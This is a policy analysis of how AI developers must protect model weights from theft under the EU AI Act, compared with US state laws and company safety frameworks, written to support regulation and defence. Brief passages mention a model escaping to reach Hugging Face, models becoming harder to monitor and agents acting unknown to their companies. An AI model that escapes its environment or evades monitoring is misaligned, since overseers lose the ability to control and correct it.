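Some confirmed leaks happened after the developer shared a model with outsiders, without a break-in at the developer. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within two weeks someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024, Mistral AI's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The evidence for both leaks is good, because anyone could examine the Llama files and Mistral acknowledged its leak. Both cases support holding outside recipients to the same Security Goal as the provider.

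OpenAI told its staff about an intrusion in early 2023, but the public did not learn of it until The New York Times reported it in 2024. According to the newspaper, a hacker read internal staff discussions about the company's technology but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. This evidence is weaker because it relies on unnamed sources, and it concerns training secrets, not model weights.

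Public cases are weak evidence of how often model weights are stolen. A person who posts weights online reveals the leak, but an intelligence service has strong reasons to keep a theft secret, and the victim may never notice it.

### A timeline for the example provider

Suppose an intruder finds a backup server that engineers forgot to put behind the limit on outgoing data. The server holds a readable copy of an unreleased version of the model, without safeguards. At 02:00 the intruder starts copying all 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which takes 27 minutes.

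| Time | What the provider does | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 02:10 | An alarm sounds. Staff cut the connection at 02:30, three minutes too late | Nothing yet, but the five days start once staff know or suspect that weights have left |
| Day 0, by 06:00 | Disables accounts, replaces keys, saves logs and asks its hosts to check their copies | A telephone call to the AI Office and the police |
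| Day 1 | Uses its register of copies to identify the stolen version and begins warning those at risk | Any early warning that the Cyber Resilience Act requires |
| Day 3 | Checks whether the server also held customer data | A GDPR notice, if required |
| Day 5 | Records what it knows and what it is still investigating | Initial report to the AI Office |
| Day 30 | Repeats its risk assessment, and management approves the updated Model Report | Access for the AI Office by day 37 |
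| Day 33 | Continues to search for copies | First interim report |
| Day 61 | Completes the root-cause analysis | Second interim report |
| Day 75 | Finishes its corrective measures, including a search for other forgotten servers | No separate report due |
| Day 135 | Completes its record of the incident | Last day for the final report |

If the provider sends its initial report early, the interim deadlines also move earlier. If it finds another stolen copy or open route after day 75, it should reopen the incident and resume interim reports.

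## Proving adequacy to the AI Office without exposing the defences

The example provider has to convince the AI Office that a crime syndicate could not steal its weights. A report detailed enough to do this could also show a syndicate where to attack. The provider therefore has to decide how much to write down, who may read it and what evidence can replace a description of the defences.

### What the AI Office receives

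Measure 7.3 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists what a Model Report must cover on security:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures the provider has put in place
- how those measures meet the goal, including how far they align with relevant standards or guidance
- a justification for each default measure that the provider has replaced

Under Measure 7.4, the provider also attaches any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. This rule has two weaknesses. A provider that never commissions a security review has nothing to attach and does not have to explain why, although it would have to explain not using an outside model evaluator. A provider could also sign a confidentiality agreement that keeps the reviewer's findings from the AI Office. The example provider's contracts with reviewers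 should expressly allow it to share their reports with the office.

Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market. The provider may redact the report only if a national security law that applies to the provider requires it, so it may not redact to protect trade secrets or to guard against a leak.

The national security exception is narrow, but if a government helped a provider reach SL5 and classified the details, the AI Office might receive a report with the strongest defences redacted. The provider should then at least state which objective each redacted measure serves.

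### How much detail is enough

A report without redactions can still leave out operational detail. The Code asks for a "detailed justification" of why the model's risks are acceptable, but only for a "description" of the security measures. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, but not of security measures. They must still keep track of their security processes and key decisions, but may leave those records in separate places until the AI Office asks for them. Storing the records separately also prevents a thief who steals one file from getting a complete guide to the defences.

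The report must therefore mention every control, but it need not explain how to operate each one. The Code's recitals tie the level of detail to the risk, so a more dangerous model needs a fuller account. If a report is too vague to judge, the AI Office can formally request more detail.

The provider can decide what to include in the report by asking whether a control would still work if an attacker knew about it. The report should state the provider's limit of 20 gigabytes a year for research servers, because a thief who knew the limit would still need 25 years to take a four-bit copy of the model. It should leave out the setting of an alarm for transfers above 1 gigabyte an hour, because a thief who knew the setting could stay below it by moving 0.9 gigabytes an hour and finish in about 23 days.

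| Question for the AI Office | Detail that helps to answer it | Detail that mostly helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights? | Number of people, their roles and the approvals they need | Names and working hours |
| Are software updates prompt? | Deadlines and how often staff meet them | The current list of unfixed flaws |
| Where are the copies? | Number of copies, countries and protection for each type | Street addresses and machine names |
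| Did testers find weaknesses? | How far they got, and what the provider has fixed | Instructions for a route that is still open |

If a serious weakness has not been fixed, the provider has to disclose it, because leaving it out would make the report misleading. The provider can describe the possible effect and give a repair date without giving the steps of the attack.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information, so the summary only has to describe the security measures at a high level.

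The example provider should still publish the class of attacker it aims to stop and whether outsiders have tested its defences. A syndicate learns little from knowing that the provider is trying to stop syndicates. Admitting that a state might succeed is more awkward, but intelligence services can probably work that out themselves. Publishing the goal also lets outsiders notice if the provider lowers it.

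### What tests can and cannot show

A list of controls shows what a provider has installed, but not whether those controls work. Appendix 4.5 of the Code therefore has signatories obtain assurance that their measures meet the Security Goal, and it lists seven kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent security review | Design errors, and controls that exist only on paper | The security of anything outside the agreed scope |
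| Red-teaming (hired or in-house attackers) | A working route to the weights | That no other route exists |
| Bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who find flaws) | Flaws in public-facing services | The security of the research cluster |
| Personnel integrity tests | Whether staff refuse and report a suspicious request | How someone would act under real threats or debt |
| Secure channel for outside reports | How quickly the provider acts on warnings | Problems that no outsider has seen |
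| Detection software on all networks and devices | Which machines it monitors and which attacks it has caught | Attacks that it does not recognise |
| Security response team | How fast staff stop an intruder | What happens if no alarm sounds |

The Code requires the first three only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The other four have no such qualifier, so a signatory cannot omit integrity tests or a response team just because it considers them unnecessary. It would have to show that a replacement achieves the same objective.

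A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a provider's defences are adequate. Suppose the example provider hires attackers four times and they fail each time. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, four failures would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a 53% chance of success per attempt. The provider would need 59 failures in a row to bring that figure down to 5%. No company will run 59 full exercises, so the AI Office should also look at how far the attackers got, which controls stopped them and when staff noticed.

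Hired attackers also have less time than real ones. Six testers working for eight weeks put in about 11 person-months, whereas ten criminals working for six months put in 60. The provider can partly make up for this by giving the testers a working employee login, so they don't spend time getting through the outer defences.

The Code does not explain what an integrity test involves. The provider could have a tester pose as a colleague and ask an administrator to skip the second approval for a copy. Offering staff a fake bribe would be more realistic, but it could damage trust and raise employment law problems. The AI Office needs the overall results but does not need the names of those who failed.

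### When outside review becomes necessary

The Code calls for outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company with a large security team could therefore decide that it never needs outside validation, and the people deciding this may be the ones whose work an outsider would review.

The glossary limits this freedom by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. On that definition, the example provider needs an outside review in at least four situations:

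- Its own staff have no experience of attacking systems as a crime syndicate would.
- Only the people who built an important control are able to test it.
- The finding that theft risk is acceptable depends heavily on a control that no outsider has examined.
- Its team failed to notice a breach or a near miss.

The second situation is open to dispute, because "expertise" normally means skill, which the builders may already have. But skilled people can overlook their own assumptions. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes an elite outside team, so a provider that aims to stop OC3 attackers without such a team should explain why.

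An independent reviewer must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. An ordinary fee can't count as financial dependence, because then no signatory could pay for an independent review. A security firm that earns half its income from the signatory would probably fail the test.

### The first information requests

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This fits Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, which may be the date of Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that she posted it that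 weekend.

Accounts also differ on who received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports a spokesman's statement that requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. On 1 September the Commission repeated that figure and named two subjects: copyright, and model safety and security. Euractiv and Mondaq apply the figure to the copyright requests alone. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The best reading is that more than 30 companies received some kind of request and a smaller, unpublished number had to answer questions about security.

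The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. In an interview that Rhein-Zeitung (2026) published on 9 October, Virkkunen identified OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies without naming them. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies received the security questions. She had said in August that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so a company's absence from the list is weak evidence about its security.

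Constantin reported in October that the security questions covered theft of the model and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Other questions covered how much access outside evaluators receive, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that it was not public in October whether the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were simple requests or formal decisions. Mätzler later gave the title of the August letters as "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies must still respond, and that silence can lead to a second request and then a fine.

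In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said the AI Office was analysing the companies' replies and had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, 6 November (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

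Some October coverage, such as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, described the requests as a new investigation. This coverage probably concerned the August letters, since Virkkunen's November account mentions only two rounds. By early December there was no public report of an infringement finding or a fine.

Virkkunen's explanation for the second round shows the limits of supervision through documents. She said incident reports had not given the Commission an overall picture, it had learned of some cases from the press, and companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A provider can answer every question honestly and still omit an intrusion it never noticed. The example provider should therefore include evidence of how well it detects intrusions, as well as the number it found.

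### Whether the AI Office can protect what it receives

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The Code's recitals apply this article to everything that signatories send to the AI Office.

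Article 78, like Article 55, does not define "adequate", and it does not specify which attackers to defend against. But the AI Office probably needs stronger security than some of the companies it supervises. A collection of reports on how every leading developer protects its weights would interest an intelligence service more than any single report, so the systems that store the collection would need to stop attackers more capable than OC3.

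Measure 7.7 allows a provider to give access through a "sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office". The provider cannot insist on its own channel, but it can ask who holds the decryption keys, how many officials can open the file and when the office will delete it. Because the measure requires "access", the AI Office could also agree to read the most sensitive parts on a system that prevents copying.

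When the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the accused company access to the file. If the file against a rival contained the example provider's documents, the rival's employees would see only redacted versions, but its named outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read them in full, under terms that forbid them to pass anything on. The Commission can require them to read the documents on its premises and, in exceptional cases, can withhold a document. The example provider should mark its business secrets when it submits them, since it may not know which file they will end up in.

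The AI Office's staffing affects both its ability to keep details of a provider's defences secret and its ability to judge whether they are adequate. The Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The safety unit is well short of the 100 staff that the Code's drafters wanted, although ENISA also provides support.

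The AI Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose fields include the cybersecurity of providers. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, each has signed a confidentiality declaration. Most work at universities, whose security is seldom designed to keep out intelligence services. The AI Office should show a provider's sensitive material only to the few members who need it, preferably on the Office's own machines.

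### Inspections, assessors and attestation

An **on-site inspection** would let officials see the controls without taking away a description of them. They could watch an engineer request a copy of the weights, check that the system requires a second approval, and read sensitive records in a closed room. The AI Office probably cannot enter premises to check a model's security, so the provider would have to offer the visit.

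For visits to providers, record-keeping is a harder problem than staffing. If officials leave with only brief notes, the Commission may later struggle to prove an infringement. If two officials spent two weeks at each of 15 providers twice a year, the visits would take 120 person-weeks, or about three full-time staff. With 100 providers, they would require about 18 staff.

The Commission has a formal power to evaluate models, and the implementing regulation makes it broad. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026 and allows the Commission to request access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model, which can include every level of access that the provider's employees have. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also preparing its own secure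 test environments.

Such an evaluation could weaken security. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. While this logging is off, a thief who took over an evaluator's account would be much harder to notice. The example provider should ask to keep a separate meter that counts only the total data leaving the server. The meter would reveal nothing about the evaluators' questions, so switching it off should not be necessary.

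An **accredited assessor** could examine everything and give the AI Office only a finding, such as "meets the OC3 goal", so that fewer people hold the details. No accreditation scheme for this purpose seems to exist, and Article 55 gives such a finding no special legal effect. The closest model is the independent expert the Commission can appoint to carry out an evaluation.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission considers these experts' ownership and their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It also checks their information security before appointing them, and can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential material. A provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

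These conditions may exclude some of the most knowledgeable assessors, because few security firms understand the systems of leading AI companies, and those that do have often learned by working for those companies. An assessor that examined several providers would also become an attractive target for attackers.

The larger objection is that if the AI Office receives only the assessor's finding, it must trust a judgement it cannot check. If the assessor misses a forgotten backup server, nobody at the office will have seen the evidence that might have revealed the mistake. The office should therefore set the questions, receive the assessor's main reasons and have the right to inspect a sample of the working papers, which can stay at the provider's site.

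**Attestation** can replace description only for narrow facts. A signed hardware report can show the AI Office that the marketplace copy runs approved software in confidential mode, without revealing its code. Officials could check such reports daily instead of yearly. Someone they trust would still have to review the approved software, and attestation cannot detect bribed staff or copies of the model stored on offline disks.

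With almost no extra effort, the provider can also send the AI Office a digital fingerprint of its full internal security file when it submits its Model Report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about a long file's contents. If the office later asks for the file, it can use the fingerprint to check that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that it was accurate.

None of these alternatives can replace the Model Report. The example provider should put its argument in the report, let an assessor examine the details that would most help an attacker, and use attestation on machines that support it.

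### A security argument for the example provider

The following could open the security part of the provider's Model Report. The test results are invented.

> A crime syndicate or an insider would probably fail to obtain a usable copy of any unpublished version of our model. We assume the attacker is ten professionals with several months and €1 million, or an employee with legitimate access (RAND's class OC3). We do not claim to stop standard state operations. No more than 20 people can copy the weights, and every full copy needs two approvals. A separate device limits what our research servers can send out to 20 gigabytes a year in total. We control the keys to every hosted copy, and the marketplace copy runs only under confidential computing. Six outside testers attacked us for eight weeks, starting with an engineer's login. They reached an encrypted copy but not its key, and our staff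 noticed them on day nine. In ten drills, staff cut a suspicious connection after 12 minutes on average and 21 minutes at worst. We also searched for unlisted copies and deleted the two we found. Some doubt remains because the training cluster does not use confidential computing, so one of the host's technicians might read weights in memory. Our testers also had less time than a syndicate would. If a server were missing from our outgoing limits, a thief could send out a four-bit copy in seven minutes, before our staff reacted.

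The AI Office should question the provider most closely about the two unlisted copies. The responses in the drills were too slow to stop a thief with a compressed copy and a fast connection, so the claim depends on every copy being behind a limit on outgoing data. The search showed that the register of copies was incomplete. The provider should explain how the two copies came to exist, whether they were behind a limit and how often it will repeat the search. If it can't, the evidence doesn't support the word "probably" in the claim.

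| Part of the argument | Public summary | AI Office | Assessor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | In full | In full | Nothing further |
| Attacker | Syndicates and insiders, but not states | The reasons for choosing OC3 and the trigger for moving to OC4 | Raw intelligence about particular groups |
| Controls | General types, such as two-person approval | Every control, with its limits and deadlines | Alarm settings, machine names and approvers' names |
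| Test results | Whether outsiders tested the defences, and when | Results, repairs and the reviewers' reports | Full attack steps and raw logs |
| Remaining doubt | That a state operation might succeed | Every known weakness, its possible effect and the repair date | The exact location of each weakness and how to exploit it |

The last column covers what the provider does not volunteer to the AI Office. If the Office formally requests any of it, the provider has to answer, but it can propose that officials read the material on site.

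## Comparing EU expectations with United States law and developers' own rules

The example provider's security file for the AI Office may also have to satisfy authorities in the United States, where three states have passed laws on the most advanced models. The provider may also have published its own security promises, which can conflict with the state laws or the EU's expectations, just as those can conflict with each other.

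### Whether the state laws reach the example provider

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The example provider's training run takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, so Article 55 applies to the provider but the California law does not. However, later fine-tuning and other training also count towards the California total, and another 10^25 operations, about 11 days on the same cluster, would bring the model to the threshold. A company that has begun training counts as a frontier developer once it intends to use enough computation to reach the California threshold.

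Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish its security practices. This means a company that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York has adopted the same revenue test, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figure for the Illinois audit. From here on, this report assumes that the example provider trains a little longer and passes both thresholds.

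### What the states require

In California, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

This clause covers tampering more clearly than Commitment 6 of the Code, which is mostly about copying. But it is narrower in that it omits the physical infrastructure and does not cover an intruder who runs a model on the developer's own servers without modifying or transferring the weights.

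Like the Code, the law does not define "unreleased". "Unpublished" is the better reading here too, because the security clause refers to unreleased *weights*. Another part of the law requires developers to publish a model's "release date", which suggests that a model sold through an interface has been released, even if its weights have not been published.

The developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, as long as it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1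 million per violation.

California's reporting rule is weak on theft. Unauthorised access to model weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a syndicate copied the example provider's model but had not yet used it, the provider would have five days to report the theft under the Code and probably nothing to report in California. California's deadline for reportable incidents is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

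**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the New York and California frameworks as similar, including on cybersecurity practices, but notes that New York sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the March 2026 amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

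**Illinois** is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual independent audit of the developer's compliance with the Act and an assessment of its internal compliance controls. The penalties match New York's.

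The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the developer meets its obligations, including those in its own framework. If the framework requires two approvals for every full copy of the weights, the auditor can look for those approvals, but has little to check if the framework includes only a commitment to "industry-leading security". The example provider can make the audit more useful by putting its Security Goal in the published framework.

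### Federal rules and guidance

No federal law in force requires AI developers in general to protect their weights. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation.

The main presidential measure is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for that access, but sets no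 security standard for the developer's own servers. It also rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing.

In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework, which was still secret. A provider can hardly cite it to the AI Office as evidence of an accepted standard while it remains unpublished.

Defence contractors face a stricter regime. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework covers weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to build a system, including the training secrets that Commitment 6 leaves out. Its strictest tier must protect AI to a level similar to that of national security systems, the government's most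 sensitive computers. The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), these requirements are to apply to companies through procurement rules and the Pentagon's certification programme for contractors. They would bind the example provider only if it worked for the Pentagon. Lawfare reports that another section of the same law directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states. That guidance could help any provider that aims to defend against OC4 attackers, even if it never sells to the government.

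**NIST**, the US standards agency, proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025. They adapt its general catalogue of security controls to five situations, including AI development. The overlays are voluntary unless a contract or another rule adopts them, but they could gain legal weight indirectly. California requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, and section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's publications. Overlays are also convenient for auditors because each control has a number and a defined setting. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models in cooperation with developers. Its tests mainly concern what models can do and how users can misuse them, so a good result is not evidence that the weights are safe from theft.

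Several bills could change this picture in 2027:

- The FRONTIER Act would cover developers training models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that its sponsor Lori Trahan now wants stronger state laws to survive it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that she may proceed without her Republican co-author.
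- The American AI Security Act would make NSA review compulsory before release. The reviews would look for dangerous capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
- A Senate bill on Pentagon contractors, published by the U.S. Congress, would count theft or exfiltration of weights as an incident in itself, with no need for anyone to be hurt.

### What the White House accord promises

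On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the work.

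The AI accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits companies to monitor their models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is meant to protect other people from the model, and would apply to an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face. The four commitments do not expressly cover a criminal copying the model's weights.

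The outside assessments could still produce useful evidence if a company has them cover theft. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two signatories could both report a clean assessment after very different tests.

### What developers have promised

Company frameworks often specify how much security a dangerous model needs in more detail than the laws do. They also change frequently. The terms below come from 2025 editions unless otherwise dated, so a supervisor should check them against the edition in force.

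Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied its ASL-3 security standard to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, or could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The standard was meant to stop most criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company and, after an amendment in May 2025, sophisticated insiders. A rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause development when safeguards are inadequate.

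**OpenAI's** Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development. The April 2025 edition lists types of control, such as layered defences and outside audits, but does not name a class of attacker they must withstand. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly disclose the adjustment.

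**Google DeepMind's** Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is meant to stop lone professionals, while the non-state attackers in the Code include organised groups with €1 million. Google has signed the Code, so it would probably fall short of its commitment in Europe if it applied only SL2 to a model that helps with weapons. Its actual security may well be better than SL2.

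Meta's Frontier AI Framework limits access to a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. For the most dangerous class of model, Meta promises to stop development and prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Article 55 does not limit security obligations to what is commercially practicable. Because Meta has not signed the Code, the AI Office would have to assess its compliance directly.

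**xAI** claims in its Risk Management Framework that its security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. This attacker is close to the minimum in the Code, and the claim does not depend on a capability threshold, but it does not cover state attackers.

**Mistral** has signed the Code, so it must have a Security Goal that covers insiders and non-state outsiders for any systemic-risk model within Commitment 6. It does not have to publish the full goal, which makes it harder for the public to compare with other developers' commitments.

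### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Assets covered | Named attacker | Trigger | Outside check | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Model and physical infrastructure | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the provider expects | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | AI Office; independent review as appropriate | Summary, if necessary | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
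| California | Unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | No audit required | Framework, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Set out in the developer's cybersecurity practices | Left to the framework | Frontier model and over $500 million revenue | No audit required | Framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
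| Illinois, framework and audit from 2028 | Set out in the developer's cybersecurity practices | Left to the framework | Frontier model and over $500 million revenue | Annual independent audit | Framework, with rules on publishing audit results | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Pentagon contracts (section 1513) | Weights, code, methods and data | Highly capable cyber attackers | A contract for covered AI | Contractor certification, once in the rules | None required | Depends on the contract |
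| White House accord | No express mention of weights | None | Training or deploying frontier models | Independent auditor or evaluator | None promised | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 standard | Weights | Most non-state attackers; not targeted state attacks or sophisticated insiders | Help with weapons; automated junior research | Company's choice | Policy | None of its own |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Models and related systems | No class named | "High" or "Critical" capability | Outside audits | Framework | None of its own |
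| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Weights | Those in RAND's SL2 to SL4 | Capability thresholds | Company's choice | Framework | None of its own |
| Meta, 2025 | Models | No class named | High or critical risk | Company's choice | Framework | None of its own |
| xAI, 2025 | Critical model information | Motivated non-state actors | None for this promise | Company's choice | Framework | None of its own |
| Mistral | As in the EU row | As in the EU row | As in the EU row | As in the EU row | As in the EU row | As in the EU row |

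The company frameworks have no penalties of their own, but a large frontier developer violates California law if it doesn't follow the framework it published under that law.

### Results, plans and movable thresholds

Broadly, the EU requires a result, US states require a published plan, and companies set thresholds that they can change. The wording of the rules mostly supports this summary, but each part needs a qualification.

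Article 55 requires a result and not just a well-written plan, because a provider must "ensure" adequate protection. But it does not require providers to prevent every theft of a model. A theft is evidence of inadequate security but does not prove it, and a fine requires intent or negligence. Under the Code, the provider also makes the first decision about which attackers it must defend against, which makes the EU system look more like the American one than the word "ensure" suggests. The difference is that the AI Office can reject the provider's choice.

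The state laws go further than requiring publication, because California's requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. A developer that promises only to keep its weights on company servers, and does so, would probably satisfy California's security clause but fail Article 55 if a crime syndicate could easily break in. If a developer promises to stop state intelligence services but can stop only crime syndicates, its security might be adequate under Article 55, but it has broken its own framework and can face a penalty in California.

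This gives developers a reason to promise little. California forbids materially false or misleading statements, but that rule doesn't require ambitious promises. Its exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith doesn't extend to the duty to comply with published promises. If the example provider published a promise to register every copy of its weights, the two unlisted copies it later found could put it in breach even if it had honestly believed the register was complete.

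California's law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law does not require a regulator to decide whether the developer's assessment is correct.

Companies can still change their thresholds. California now requires large developers to disclose and explain any change publicly, but it does not require the explanation to be sound. A provider that relaxed its own policy would still owe the AI Office the same protection under Article 55.

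### One security file for all of them

The example provider should keep one internal file with its inventory, controls, test results and incident records, and prepare each authority's documents from it. Separate files would cost more and could contradict each other, which is risky because both the EU and California penalise misleading statements.

A provider can use most of the same evidence under all of these rules. For example, if hired attackers try and fail to copy the model's weights, the provider can cite the results in its Model Report, show them to an Illinois auditor and possibly use them in an assessment under the accord. The provider could also hire one firm for both the Illinois audit and the Code's independent security review, if the firm meets both sets of independence rules. The two jobs would need separate written scopes, because an audit of compliance with a framework does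 not show that the defences work.

For Brussels, the provider would have to add:

- the attackers it aims to stop, and why the risk from the others is acceptable
- security measures for the buildings and rented machines, beyond the weights themselves
- an explanation of how each replacement for one of the Code's default measures meets the same objective
- details it redacted from its public framework for security or commercial reasons
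- reports of stolen weights even when nobody has been injured

To comply with the American laws, the provider would also need a public framework with yearly reviews, reasons for any changes, the regular summaries for California and a way to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. It should draft the public framework last and promise only what its internal file shows it already does. For example, it could safely promise that "two people approve every full copy" if its system enforces that rule, but it could not support a claim that "no one can steal our weights."

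### Whether company practice sets the state of the art

The Code's recitals say that security measures should often match "at least the state of the art". With no harmonised standard for Article 55, the AI Office may look at what leading developers do. In the United States, California law already refers to industry practice by requiring a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The office of Senator Wiener, who sponsored the bill, describes it as codifying voluntary commitments that several developers had already made. The California Legislature found that publishing such frameworks had become an industry best practice, though not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

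Regulators have good reasons to use company practice as a benchmark. If three competitors require two approvals before anyone copies their model weights, a fourth can't plausibly claim that the control is impossible. Practice also changes faster than law. A regulator that waited for a European standard might have no specific measure to cite for years, but it can ask a provider now why it does less than its rivals.

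The objection is that a handful of firms would then set their own legal standard. They could all neglect the same expensive control, and each could defend itself by citing the others. Competition can also lower the standard. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax requirements after a rival takes more risk, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite makes a pause depend on whether it is ahead of competitors. Under the accord, the six signatories will meet to establish "standards and best practices", and no public body will decide whether those are strict enough.

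In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. An American appeals court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard. The case doesn't bind anyone applying EU law, but its reasoning applies well to securing model weights.

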